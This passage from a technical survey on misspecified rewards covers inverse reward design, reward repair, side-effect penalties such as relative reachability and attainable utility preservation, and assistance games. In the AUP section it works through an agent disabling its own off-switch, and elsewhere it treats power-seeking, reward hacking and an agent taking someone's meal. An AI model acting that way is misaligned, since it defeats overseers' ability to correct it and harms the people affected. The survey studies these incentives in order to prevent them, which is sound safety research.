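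Their example is an assistant that books flights. Alice would pay \$5 to avoid a stop and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, her proxy penalizes price and stops, and the assistant correctly picks a \$7 nonstop flight. She never notices that she forgot overnight flights, and the assistant later books one. Inverse reward design can't prevent this, because it learns from the proxy only that the \$7 flight was the best in training. So the assistant offers Alice a choice between two rewards that both ignore stops. Under one it would book a \$6 flight, and under the other an \$8 daytime flight. She wants neither but prefers the second, and the assistant learns that she minds flying overnight.

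The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. This is its uncertainty about the answer, minus the part that would remain even if it knew the true reward:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \mathcal{H}[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\,\mathcal{H}[\text{answer} \mid r^*]$$

The subtraction matters because the designer may answer at random when two options are equally good, and the agent would learn nothing from a random answer. Several small questions can also reveal more than a single large one. A perfectly rational designer choosing from three proxies can make three different choices, but answers about pairs can reveal which of six rankings is correct. In the experiments, as few as five randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions did better than random ones.

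This helps with overnight flights but not with lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training. If no training trajectory can touch lava, the designer's choice between two rewards can't depend on how they score it. Their agent also plans with the average of its posterior, so it isn't cautious about what it failed to learn.

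Liampas addresses both problems. The robot groups the environments it encounters during deployment into batches, and the designer answers the same question separately for each environment. The robot updates its posterior and carries it over to the next batch. Until it knows more, it has to plan cautiously, because it will encounter the lava before anyone can answer a question about it.

To test this, Liampas introduced new features with each batch. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best possible behaviour, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. While the robot was unsure, the cautious planner earned much less than one that used the average reward, and the gap closed at about the time the average planner's behaviour became optimal. So the robot avoids the gold at first, but only until the designer has given it enough answers.

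These results depend on an ideal designer, simulated in both studies by a program that knew the true reward and answered with some random error. A real person would have to look at the behaviour each reward produces and judge which is better, 40 times in Liampas's test. The experimenters also fixed the number of questions in advance, which avoids the problem that risk-averse agents may prefer not to ask. An agent that decides for itself whether to ask needs some way to value an answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the expected reward of acting now with that of acting after an answer, taking the cost of asking into account.

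### Recent work

In 2017, inverse reward design was computationally limited to small problems because the robot had to solve a planning problem repeatedly to form its posterior. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* by learning from people's rankings of demonstrations. To check a candidate reward, their method only has to add up the rewards along each demonstration and check that the totals fit the rankings. It drew 100,000 samples from a posterior for an Atari game in five minutes on a laptop. Bajgar and colleagues have since learned a posterior from raw Atari images and demonstrations alone. Their agent scored 19.7 at Pong, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that learns only a single estimate.

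Neither of these methods starts from a written proxy, but the second approximation above turns a proxy into pretend demonstrations, so similar methods might work for inverse reward design. A harder problem is that cautious planning relies on the tails of the posterior, where fast approximations tend to be least accurate. Bajgar and colleagues found this in their own method. Its cautious policy averaged 49.7 over the worst 10% of rewards, compared with 62.1 for the reference method's policy.

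Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do without a posterior, arguing that people find it hard to supply a prior over rewards and that learned priors may be brittle. Instead, they learn a correction to add to the proxy reward. A person compares runs of a policy trained on the proxy with runs of a reference policy, such as one already in use. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse run rather than raise the score of the better one. In tests with simulated preferences on four tasks, including insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions, it matched or beat every alternative they tried. But the agent has to do the wrong thing before anyone can object to it, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so when the agent could break a real vase.

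Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep worst-case planning but replace the posterior with a single assumption. They suppose that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy over the situations a reference policy visits, and they plan for the worst reward that fits. In situations the reference policy never visits, the assumption places no limit on how bad the reward could be, so gold and lava are again equally alarming. Elsewhere, after rescaling the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the problem reduces to maximizing

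$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ departs from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the situations it visits and the actions it takes. Planning for the worst case has become a matter of earning the proxy reward and paying a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. With $r = 1$ the penalty disappears, and with $r = 0.6$ it has a weight of 0.8 against 0.6 for the proxy.

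Liu and colleagues recognize that this can be too conservative, so they also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Both versions had better worst-case scores than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. When the policies were scored with features that weren't available in training, the general version lost little of its advantage, while the known-features version lost more. The designer still has to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for a traffic task to 0.9 for insulin dosing.

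## How side-effect penalties are calculated

Liu and colleagues arrived at a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour through worst-case planning, but a designer can also write a penalty directly, without a posterior. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the true reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat everything else. Designers can usually write the first part, but the second would have to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task, so they use a penalty for large changes as a rough substitute. The penalty relies on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so that most large changes make it worse.

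Most proposals replace the written reward $R$ with

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, d(s', b)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the action, $b$ is the baseline state (for example, the state that would have followed from doing nothing), $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the weight. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, however large the reward. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from a short route doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

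### Why irreversibility is a poor measure

The simplest $d$ asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$\rho(x,y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N}\big]$$

$N$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. If $\gamma_r = 1$, the number of steps doesn't matter, and the reachability $\rho$ is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$. The irreversibility penalty is $1 - \rho(s,b)$, where $s$ is the agent's current state.

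This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does one thing it can't undo, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. A robot that has broken the first vase has no reason to spare the rest. If the task requires an irreversible action, the penalty gives no protection. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would be penalized equally.

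One of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds illustrates the problem. A box blocks the agent's path to its goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. After taking the longer route, the agent could push the box back, but it would end up on the other side of the box from where it started. Neither route therefore lets it restore the exact starting state. Both receive a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the quicker one.

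### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 penalty looks at every state, not only the baseline, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s,b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(b,x) - \rho(s,x),\, 0\big)$$

$|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, which is a much larger loss than pushing it to the right causes.

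With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty counts only states the agent can no longer reach. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, it also counts delays. If a state goes from 5 steps away to 15, its reachability drops from 0.95 to 0.86, so the penalty applies even to changes the agent could reverse.

This measure's penalty grows with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose a room holds many vases, each whole or broken, and the robot can go anywhere in it. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, because that vase is whole in half of them. The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken several has little reason to be careful with the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much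 more about reaching some states than others. Suitable weights could also make the tenth vase add more to the penalty, but the penalty would then depend on someone's judgment of what matters.

### Attainable utility preservation

In AUP, the designer supplies auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and the agent learns a Q-function $Q_i$ for each $R_i$. Turner and colleagues then compare taking action $a$ with the no-op action $\varnothing$, and the agent's reward becomes

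$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is the penalty, which adds up the changes in what the agent could achieve under each auxiliary reward. The denominator is the scale term, the total the agent could achieve under those rewards after doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the scale term corrects for the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards, because doubling them all doubles both terms and leaves the ratio unchanged.

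In the vase example with a single auxiliary reward, suppose the attainable auxiliary value is 20 if the robot does nothing and 12 if it breaks the vase. The scaled penalty for breaking it is $|12 - 20|/20 = 0.4$, so the short route scores $10 - 0.4\lambda$. If the detour leaves the auxiliary value at 20, it incurs no penalty and still scores 8. The robot therefore takes the detour when $\lambda$ is above 5.

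The weight can also be too high. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal usually ends the episode, after which the agent can get no more auxiliary reward. The penalty for that last step equals the scale term, so finishing lowers the score by $\lambda$. Since the goal is worth 1, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. If reaching the door had the same effect in the vase example, the short route would score $10 - 1.4\lambda$, the detour $8 - \lambda$ and staying put 0. The robot would take the detour only if $\lambda$ were between 5 and 8.

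Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who does this in steps can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In this example, the robot stands still at $\lambda = 9$, but if the designer halves the weight to 4.5, it breaks the vase.

The choice of zero point for an auxiliary reward can also cause trouble. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which behaviour is best for it, but it changes the scale. If the two values were 120 and 112 instead of 20 and 12, the penalty for breaking the vase would be only $8/120$, and the robot would break it unless $\lambda$ were above 30. If finishing still carried a penalty of $\lambda$, no weight would work, because the robot would break the vase at any weight up to about 9.4 and stay put at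 any higher one. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead. That penalty is a difference between Q-values, so the constant cancels.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* presents a later version that drops the scale and uses the average absolute change in Q-value over the auxiliary rewards. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 8, and the agent leaves the vase intact for any $\lambda$ above 0.25. This version is simpler, but the right weight depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Overman and Bayati also leave out the scale, because their method adjusts the weight while the agent is running.

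### The future-task reward

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. Instead of paying a penalty, the agent earns an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

$$r_{\text{future}}(s) = \lambda\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

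$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is task $i$, and each task is to reach one particular goal state. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach that goal from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task stops at any given step. To estimate the sum, the agent draws some possible next tasks at random, simulates doing each one from its current state, and averages the discounted rewards.

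Suppose half of the possible next tasks need a whole vase, and every task the robot can still do has a value of 0.9. The average value is 0.9 after the detour and 0.45 after the short route. The detour then scores $8 + 0.9\lambda$ and the short route $10 + 0.45\lambda$, so the robot takes the detour if $\lambda$ is above about 4.4.

Unlike with AUP, the agent loses nothing just by finishing the task. Because of the factor $D$, an agent whose options stay the same collects the same total future-task reward whether it finishes early, late or never. This also makes the weight easier to choose. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues had tuned the weights using a hidden performance score. Here they used the highest weight at which the agent still earned the full reward for its current task, which a designer can find without that score.

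An agent that wants to keep future tasks possible may also stop other people from doing things. If someone is about to eat a meal, every task involving that food is about to disappear, and the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count a future task only to the extent that it would have been possible by default. When nothing happens at random, this replaces $V_i(s)$ with the smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(b)$. What the agent loses compared with the baseline is then

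$$V_i(b) - \min\big(V_i(s), V_i(b)\big) = \max\big(V_i(b) - V_i(s),\, 0\big)$$

This is the same as the loss for a single state in relative reachability. If the two methods use the same baseline and all goal states are equally likely, they therefore give the agent the same incentives, including the small penalty for the tenth vase.

### Counting losses or all changes

All of these measures are weighted sums of changes in value:

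$$d(s,b) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(b) - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over the things whose value the agent tracks, $w_x$ is the weight on $x$, and $f$ determines which changes count. With $f(z) = \max(z,0)$ only losses count, and with $f(z) = |z|$ gains count too.

| Measure | What $x$ ranges over | Changes that usually count |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | The baseline state only | Losses |
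| Relative reachability | Every state | Losses |
| AUP | Each auxiliary reward | Losses and gains |
| Future-task reward with a baseline, nothing random | Each possible next task | Losses |

The formula applies $f$ to each item before adding the results. If it compared only totals, the agent could destroy a vase and offset the loss by gaining an unrelated option. Krakovna and colleagues raise this problem for penalties based on empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over future states.

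AUP penalizes gains in auxiliary value as well as losses, to discourage the robot from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch the robot off, so its auxiliary value is only 1 if it does nothing. If it disables the switch, the value rises to 20. If only losses counted, the penalty would be zero, and the robot could disable the switch and earn 10 for its task. When gains count too, the scaled penalty is $19/1 = 19$, which outweighs the task reward for any $\lambda$ above about 0.53. This works only if the comparison covers a long enough period to include the shutdown.

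The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for improvements. If the vase is already broken, mending it would raise the auxiliary value from 12 to 20, for a scaled penalty of $8/12$, or 0.67. This is more than the 0.4 penalty for breaking the vase, because the scale is smaller when the vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, which an impact penalty would discourage.

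*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* justifies counting only losses as a way to discourage only harm. But an agent's loss of options isn't always harmful. A robot that safely disposes of a poison can no longer do anything that requires the poison, and both kinds of penalty would count that loss against it.

A measure that ignores what people value can also favour the wrong kind of change. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the agent's penalty depends on the total mass of waste. The agent may choose a reaction that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help, because at a high enough weight the plant shuts down. A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect how bad each kind of waste is, but could make the same mistakes in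 them as in the original reward.

### What the calculations cost

Relative reachability needs a reachability value for every pair of states. A ten-by-ten grid with a robot and one box has 9,900 states, or about 98 million pairs. Adding a second, identical box raises the number of pairs to about 235 billion. AUP needs one Q-value for each combination of state, action and auxiliary reward. With five actions and 30 auxiliary rewards, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, AUP needs about 1.5 million Q-values for one box and 73 million for two.

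Krakovna and colleagues' agent learns reachability as it explores. At first, it treats every state as unreachable from any other. Whenever it moves from one state to the next, it updates every pair of states that the move connects. The method assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state.

AUP takes less computation mainly because it uses only a sample of auxiliary rewards. If it had one auxiliary reward for every state, each given only in that state, it would need about as many numbers as relative reachability. But a few rewards can be enough, as five random ones were in Turner and colleagues' gridworld with the box. Reachability methods can use samples too. For the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues averaged over 10 randomly chosen tasks. They also trained a neural network to estimate the value of any goal from any starting state, because the exact calculation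 ran out of memory on their largest puzzle.

SafeLife has billions of states, so a reward that assigned a random number to each of them would be far too hard to learn. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* instead uses a single auxiliary reward that comes from a neural network:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers use what it sees to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses each view of the grid to a single number, which becomes the auxiliary reward.
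2. The agent spends the next million steps learning a Q-function for that reward.
3. The researchers freeze the Q-function and train the agent on the task reward minus the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps, gradually raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1.

The network isn't told which parts of the grid are fragile, so the penalty protects them only if damaging them happens to change how much of this one number the agent can collect.

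### Whose abilities count

Side effects matter because of how they affect others, but relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward measure only what the agent itself will be able to do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) make this objection to all three methods in *Be Considerate*. If a household robot moves someone's medicine to a high shelf that the robot can reach but the person can't, the robot's own options barely change, so all three methods treat the move as nearly harmless. An agent's options are a reasonable proxy for other people's when they all depend on the same things, as with a fire in a shared kitchen, but a poor one when the agent is stronger, knows the passwords or has the only key.

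Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for what others can achieve afterwards. When the agent's task ends in state $s'$, its reward for the last step becomes

$$\alpha_1 R(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a possible value function for whoever acts next, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects. A cautious version replaces the average with the lowest $V(s')$. A third version counts only losses by replacing $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and the value $V$ gives the starting state.

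These versions can lead to different behaviour. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then has to leave it somewhere for others, who will come in from various entrances. With the average, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. With the worst case, it leaves the doll where it isn't too far from anyone. If only losses count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

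In another experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. The first agent received a share $\alpha_2$ of the second agent's reward as well as its own.

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
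| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so even a weight of about 1/90 on the second agent's reward is enough to make the first return it. A much larger weight can cause side effects of its own. In another example, a neighbour loses 20 in reward whenever someone walks through their garden. An agent with a weight of 1 on the neighbour's reward walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 of its own reward to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

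This approach would protect the medicine, but the agent needs to know what other people might want and what they can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not specify where a realistic distribution over value functions would come from. If the distribution omits someone, the agent gives no weight to what happens to that person, much as a planner ignores a reward outside its hypothesis space. Different people's values are also hard to put on a common scale.

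Another problem is that the agent can avoid the penalty for harm by never finishing its task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent is always able to finish. It remains possible outside those conditions, and *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), which applies the same formulas to newer kinds of agent, lists it as a complication.

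Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, repeat the objection to reachability and AUP but try to avoid guessing what people want. For each of a wide range of goals $g$ that a person might have, they calculate $C_g$, the discounted probability that the person would achieve it. They describe this as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. With the setting they recommend, a person's power is

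$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

A person who could achieve any of eight goals with certainty would have a power of 3. If each goal had only a 50% chance of success, their power would be 1. Moving the medicine out of reach would lower their power, whether or not they currently wanted the medicine.

Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms and work through simple situations, but they leave experiments to a companion paper. Their agent still needs a model of how people behave, and if that model overestimates how high someone can reach, the high shelf looks harmless to the agent again. It also tries to increase people's power as well as avoid reducing it, which gives it reasons to change things unrelated to its task.

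## Side-effect penalties read as assumptions about the unknown reward

AUP can protect against side effects even when designers draw its auxiliary rewards at random. This seems odd at first, because an agent that averages over rewards normally behaves as if it were certain of their mean. If each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the mean over many draws is close to 1/2 in every state, so an agent that maximized this mean would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

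### Why random rewards do not cancel out

AUP averages best attainable values, not rewards. Each auxiliary Q-value assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that auxiliary reward, so every reward has a policy of its own. If $V_R^\pi(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under reward $R$ and policy $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_\pi V_R^\pi(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^\pi(s)\big]$$

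On the right, the agent commits to one policy before it knows $R$, so the best it can get is the optimal value under the mean reward. On the left, it learns $R$ before choosing a policy. The difference between the two sides is the value of knowing the reward before choosing. The incentive to wait in the off-switch game is a difference of the same kind.

Suppose one state leads to a single outcome, another lets the agent choose between two, and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that plans with the mean reward is indifferent between the two states, because every outcome has a mean of 1/2. But the best available reward averages 1/2 in the first state and 2/3 in the second, because the better of two draws is below $x$ with probability $x^2$ and therefore averages $\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx = 2/3$. With $n$ outcomes the average is $n/(n+1)$, so losing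 one of two outcomes lowers it by 1/6, and losing one of ten lowers it by about 0.009.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use this kind of average to define an agent's power, which they describe as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They leave out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the rest. They get the same two fractions, with power equal to 1/2 in a state the agent can never leave and 2/3 in a state from which it can settle permanently in either of two places. These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible reward were for being switched off, the agent would have the most power when off.

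### The delayed-specification game

Average attainable value matters to an agent that will learn the true reward later. Turner and colleagues (2022) call this situation a "delayed specification assistance game". A person knows the true reward, and the agent has only a probability distribution over rewards. At some random step $t$, the person tells the agent the full reward, and from then on the agent follows the best policy for it. Until then, the agent learns nothing about the reward, and it can't affect when the person tells it. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait near many likely customers.

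Before step $t$, the agent behaves the same way whatever the true reward is, so it can treat the rewards it collects as if they came from the mean reward $\bar R$. At step $t$, it learns $R$ and can expect the best value $V_R(s_t)$ from then on. Write $\bar V(s)$ for the average of $V_R(s)$ over the distribution. A plan for the time before the message is then worth

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\Big]$$

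This is Theorem 2.7 in slightly different notation. The agent trades off the mean reward $\bar R$ it earns before the message against its average ability to pursue the goal given in the message. Only the second part matters if $\bar R$ is the same in every state, and only the first matters if the agent has equal power in every state.

The rule becomes simpler if the message has the same chance $p$ of arriving at each step. The probability that it has not come by step $i$ is $(1-p)^i$, and the probability that it comes exactly at step $i$ is $(1-p)^{i-1}p$. The terms that involve the state at step $i$ are therefore

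$$\gamma^i(1-p)^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^i(1-p)^{i-1}p\,\bar V(s_i) = \frac{\big[(1-p)\gamma\big]^i}{1-p}\Big[(1-p)\bar R(s_i) + p\,\bar V(s_i)\Big]$$

The factor $1/(1-p)$ is the same for every plan, so the agent can plan as if its reward were $(1-p)\bar R + p\bar V$ and its discount factor were $(1-p)\gamma$ (Theorem 2.9). This is an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve efficiently, whereas planning with hidden information is generally intractable. A constant $p$ also suits a designer who knows only the average wait, because it assumes as little as possible beyond that average. An average wait of 100 steps gives $p = 0.01$.

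In the example where the owner is equally likely to want the vase kept or broken, keeping it whole until the owner answers is worth 5 on average before discounting, and the detour reduces the reward by 2. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot takes the detour as long as $p$ is above about 0.0067, which means an average wait of less than about 149 steps. If the answer always took the same number of steps, the limit would be about 91 steps. The limit is higher for a random wait because the answer sometimes comes early, when it is worth more.

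### The penalty weight as a chance of correction

Dividing the reward in Theorem 2.9 by $1-p$ and subtracting the value the agent would have had by doing nothing gives Proposition 3.3:

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[\bar V(s_i^\varnothing) - \bar V(s_i)\Big]$$

Here $s_i^\varnothing$ is the state after $i$ steps of inaction, and subtracting its value lowers the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. The formula now looks like a reward with a side-effect penalty of weight $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives $p = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the average wait for a correction is $1 + 1/\lambda$ steps. A weight of 0.01 gives $p \approx 0.0099$ and an average wait of 101 steps. The average wait is 11 steps for a weight of 0.1 and 2 steps for a weight of 1.

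In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner and colleagues loosely suggested that $\lambda$ expresses how wrong the designer thinks the written reward might be. In the 2022 game, $\lambda$ depends only on how soon the agent will learn the true reward, and the distribution over rewards describes how wrong the current reward might be. The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices of $\lambda$. If a designer suspects that a reward is badly wrong but expects nobody to notice for years, $\lambda$ should be large under the 2019 interpretation and close to 0 under the 2022 one, because an option is worth little to an agent that won't find out for years whether to use it.

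A tiny penalty makes sense in that case if $\bar R$ is the mean, because $\bar R$ already includes the expected harm from breaking things. But AUP uses the written reward in place of $\bar R$. A written reward that leaves out the vase can be the mean only if people are, on average, indifferent to the vase breaking. If the loss $c$ is equally likely to be 0 or 20, an agent that plans with the mean reward spares the vase without any penalty for lost options, but an AUP agent with a small $\lambda$ breaks it.

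The weight also means something different when the agent is penalized for a change only once. In Proposition 3.3, an agent that has permanently lost $L$ in average attainable value is penalized by $\lambda L$ at every step until the correction. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.996$, these penalties add up to about $0.72L$. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so it penalizes a permanent loss only once, by $\lambda L = 0.01L$. A designer who expected a correction after 101 steps and set AUP's weight to 0.01 would therefore get a penalty about 72 times too small.

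Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their 2022 experiments, but they also multiplied the task reward by $1-\gamma$, or 0.004, so the weight was 2.5 relative to the original task reward. Neither number is a direct estimate of when a correction would come, and in the tests the correction always came at step 10.

### Auxiliary rewards and future tasks as a prior

The future-task reward fits the game more closely than AUP. Turner and colleagues describe it as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, with a uniform prior over goal states. The chance $1-\gamma$ that the current task stops at any step replaces $p$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the next task comes after 100 steps on average. Krakovna and colleagues multiply the future reward by a further weight, which they chose from values between 0.3 and 1,000. A weight of 30 is equivalent to assuming the next task matters 30 times as much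 as the current one.

The match isn't exact, because a uniform prior over goal states gives every state the same mean reward. An agent with only that prior would keep its options open but have no reason to do its current task. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by treating the current reward as known and only the next task as unknown. AUP with uniformly random auxiliary rewards needs a similar interpretation, since the mean of those rewards is also the same everywhere. Both penalties then represent uncertainty about what people will want next, but not about the current reward. To express doubt about the current reward, a designer could create each auxiliary reward by adding random errors to the written one, so that the written reward remained the mean.

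A uniform prior over states is a strange description of what people want. In a room with ten vases, only 1 of the 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases has all ten whole, so the prior makes it very unlikely that the owner wants them all intact. The prior still mostly protects the vases, because breaking one makes half of the combinations unreachable.

The prior causes more trouble when preserving an option means getting in someone's way, as when the agent takes away a meal that somebody is about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues work out when this pays in a simple case with two states, which could describe the meal. Keeping the food delays a task that requires it to be gone by only one step. Let $F(0)$ be the probability that the next task requires the food and $F(1)$ the probability that it requires the food to be gone. Without a baseline, the agent has a reason to interfere whenever

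$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, it lets the person eat only if $F(1)$ is at least 100 times $F(0)$. A uniform prior gives a far smaller ratio, though a realistic one might not.

States also differ in ways that nobody cares about, such as the exact position of every speck of dust, and independent random rewards give these differences as much weight as broken vases. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is probably impossible to make a useful impact measure that contains no information about human values. She cited the researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but the spill could matter a great deal if the water is special in some way. An agent that compares only what it can still reach cannot tell these cases apart.

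Human preferences could be included by weighting the prior over future tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback. Suppose the next task requires an object in its present condition with probability $q$ and in its changed condition otherwise, and that the agent can change the object only irreversibly. If we ignore delays, changing it lowers the average value of future tasks from 1 to $1-q$, a loss of $q$. With a uniform prior, this loss is 0.5 for both the vase and the bucket. With $q = 0.95$ for the vase and $q = 0.01$ for ordinary water, the agent would protect the vase and mostly ignore the water.

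As the weights become more accurate, the penalty comes closer to measuring the loss under the true reward, and the designer is inferring much of that reward. In the interview, Krakovna was unsure whether this would be any easier than learning human values in general, but thought a separate low-impact term might be easier for people to inspect. Bad weights also create a risk. If $q$ is wrongly close to 0, the agent has almost no reason to protect the object. A uniform prior avoids this because it never gives any state zero weight.

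Random rewards can also work better than their implausibility suggests. *Conservative Agency* argues that if the best achievable values under different rewards were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to discourage side effects. Five were enough in its box gridworld, so the paper concludes that these values tend to rise and fall together, since an agent stuck in a corner does badly under most rewards. This is good evidence about small grids, where nearly every state differs in the position of the agent or an object, but weaker evidence about a kitchen, where most differences between states are irrelevant.

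### Where AUP departs from the theorem

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP, or any other existing penalty, as a solution to their game. They hope that someone will prove conditions under which AUP solves it, and they call the choice of baseline and of which changes to count "more of an art than a science". They acknowledge that the distribution over rewards is hard to specify, but suggest that existing penalties produce behaviour that works reasonably well under many distributions.

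AUP's absolute value, which penalizes gains in attainable value as well as losses, is the hardest part to explain as a belief about the reward. An agent in the game is never worse off for gaining an option, because it can leave the option unused. If mending a broken vase raises the attainable value under some rewards, lowers it under none and sacrifices no reward, then mending it is at least as good as leaving it broken, whatever $p$ and the prior are, but AUP still penalizes the repair.

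A theorem from economics helps to show which penalties do have such an interpretation. As *Closure operators* (2022) recounts, Kreps showed in 1979 that if someone's preferences between menus satisfy a few simple axioms, that person chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes. One axiom is a desire for flexibility, which means that adding items to a menu never makes it worse. AUP violates this as soon as the agent can do more than it could at the baseline. A penalty that counts only losses can satisfy it. Take a one-off choice between outcomes with fixed rewards $u(o)$, and a baseline value $k$ that the agent can't affect. Counting only losses means capping the attainable value at $k$, and

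$$\min\big(\max_o u(o),\, k\big) = \max_o \min\big(u(o),\, k\big)$$

The agent therefore behaves as if it expected to learn a reward that never exceeds $k$. This belief is pessimistic because it implies that no new option could be better than what was available anyway.

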